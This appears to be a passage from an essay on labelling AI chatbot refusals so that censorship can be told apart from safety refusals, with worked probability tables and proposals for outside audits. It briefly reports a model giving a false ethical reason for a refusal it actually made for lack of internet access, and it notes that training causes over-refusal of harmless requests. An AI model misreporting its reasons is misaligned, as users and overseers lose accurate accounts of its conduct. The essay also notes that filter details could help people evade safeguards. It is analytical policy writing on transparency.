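Governments can also write labels. X's *Removal Requests* describes a case in which Singapore's authorities decided that a post had misquoted an official. X had to show a correction label and the government's correction to everyone who had interacted with the post. A source label should therefore name its author.

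### Wrong reasons and useful details

Models can misreport why they refuse. One cited ethical reasons for refusing a task that it could not do without internet access. The model should therefore not write the labels for its own refusals. When a filter blocks a message, software can copy the rule that triggered the block into the label.

Trained refusals are harder to label, because a model's parameters contain no record of which rule led to which refusal. A company could run a second program that matches each refused request to the most likely policy, but that program would sometimes be wrong. Some refusals would also match no policy, because training a model to refuse one kind of request can make it refuse harmless ones too. The labels should include "we don't know", and a company that used that label often would have good reason to examine its training.

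Detailed labels might also help people misuse a model. If a label included the exact phrase that triggered a filter, someone seeking instructions for a weapon could rewrite the request without it. The fields in the table avoid most of this danger because they identify the rule, such as a policy on weapons, but not how the company detects violations.

Censors can make the same argument. Google's 2012 warning highlighted the forbidden character, and the company's announcement suggested another spelling. This helped people search for a river, but it would also have helped people looking for banned political news. A label that names only the rule would be less useful to both groups.

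Mandatory labels that covered only refusals could also encourage companies to replace refusals with slanted answers. A company that did not want to display "required by Chinese law" could train its model to give the official account instead, which would need no label and would leave the user worse off than an honest refusal. To prevent this, the rule would also have to cover deliberately slanted answers, which are much harder to define and detect.

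### What if a censor writes "safety"?

Suppose a service issues 1,000 refusals, of which 300 are censorship and 700 are real safety refusals. Without labels, a user who knows these numbers should think there is a 30% chance that any refusal is censorship. If the service labels all 700 safety refusals "safety", the user can learn more or less from that label depending on how often the censor uses it too.

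| Share of censored refusals labelled "safety" | Censored refusals with the label | All refusals with the label | Chance that a labelled refusal is censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 700 | 0% |
| 10% | 30 | 730 | 4% |
| 50% | 150 | 850 | 18% |
| 100% | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |

If the censor always uses the label, it appears on every refusal and the user learns nothing from it, as with Yahoo's notice under every search. The chance that a labeled refusal is censorship stays at 30%. If the censor uses the label only 10% of the time, that chance falls to 30 in 730, or about 4%, so the label is informative even though it is sometimes false.

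The calculation assumes that users know how often the censor lies. In practice they would have to guess, and a wrong guess could make the label worse than having no label. Suppose users believe that the censor uses the label 10% of the time when it always does. They would think a labelled refusal had a 4% chance of being censorship when the real chance was still 30%. A company with a good reputation would gain the most from a false label, because more people would believe it.

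A censor might be able to mislead many users without lying. A label in Chinese could give *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", as the reason for blocking a question about 1989, and that would be consistent with China's rules. Requiring the label to name a specific rule would make this harder, because a user could look up Article 4 of those rules and see that it covers subversion as well as violence.

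A label that attributes a refusal to censorship is easier to believe, since a company seldom benefits from inventing a government order. But it sometimes does, as the newspapers that blocked European readers showed. A developer could avoid a controversial subject, blame a foreign law, and escape criticism for its own caution.

### What outside audits could add

An audit can recover some of the information lost when censored refusals are falsely labeled. Suppose there are 700 real safety refusals and 300 censored ones, and the censor labels all the censored ones "safety" too. Going by the labels alone, any refusal would have a 30% chance of being censorship. Now suppose auditors use a test, such as changing only the place named in a request, that flags 80% of the censored refusals and 10% of the real safety refusals. It would flag 240 censored refusals and 70 safety refusals, so a flagged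 refusal would have a 77% chance of being censorship. Of the 690 refusals it did not flag, 60 would be censored, or about 9%.

Those error rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real test. This kind of audit also works better on groups of requests than on a single refusal, because a model may refuse one question for several reasons.

*According to Local Laws and Corporate Policies*, a study of Google.cn in May 2008, audited an earlier set of notices in a similar way. It recorded whether Google's filtering notice appeared on searches about Tibet and Falun Gong, and compared the top ten results with those from Google's Canadian site. It found filtering in 81% of the searches and 38% of the web addresses, and attributed 6% of the filtered addresses to over-blocking. Comparing a chatbot with a downloaded model or a foreign service could similarly reveal whether the company leaves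 labels off its political refusals.

Outside tests cannot establish who required a refusal, so auditors would also need some access to the company's records. They could draw a random sample of labelled refusals and check each label against the rule recorded in the filter's log. For trained refusals, they could look at the examples and written policies the company used in post-training. If a label cited a government order, they could ask to see it or look for it in a public archive such as Lumen.

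Checking orders would work best for governments that issue them in writing. After India temporarily blocked the X accounts of several international news organisations in July 2025, CPJ's *X accuses India of press censorship after it blocks news outlets' accounts* (2025) called for more transparency about such decisions. In that case, an auditor could at least ask to see a specific demand. When a company censors because it anticipates what a vague law might require, there may be no order, and the best evidence would be the company's instructions to staff and the questions it wrote for its regulatory tests.

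A government that conceals its demands is unlikely to let independent auditors read those documents. Auditors there would have to rely on outside tests and open-weight models they can run themselves. The companies most likely to accept a full audit would be those with the least to hide, but their audits would still help users. If an audited developer's safety labels were consistently accurate, users could believe its refusals more readily than those of a company that let nobody check.
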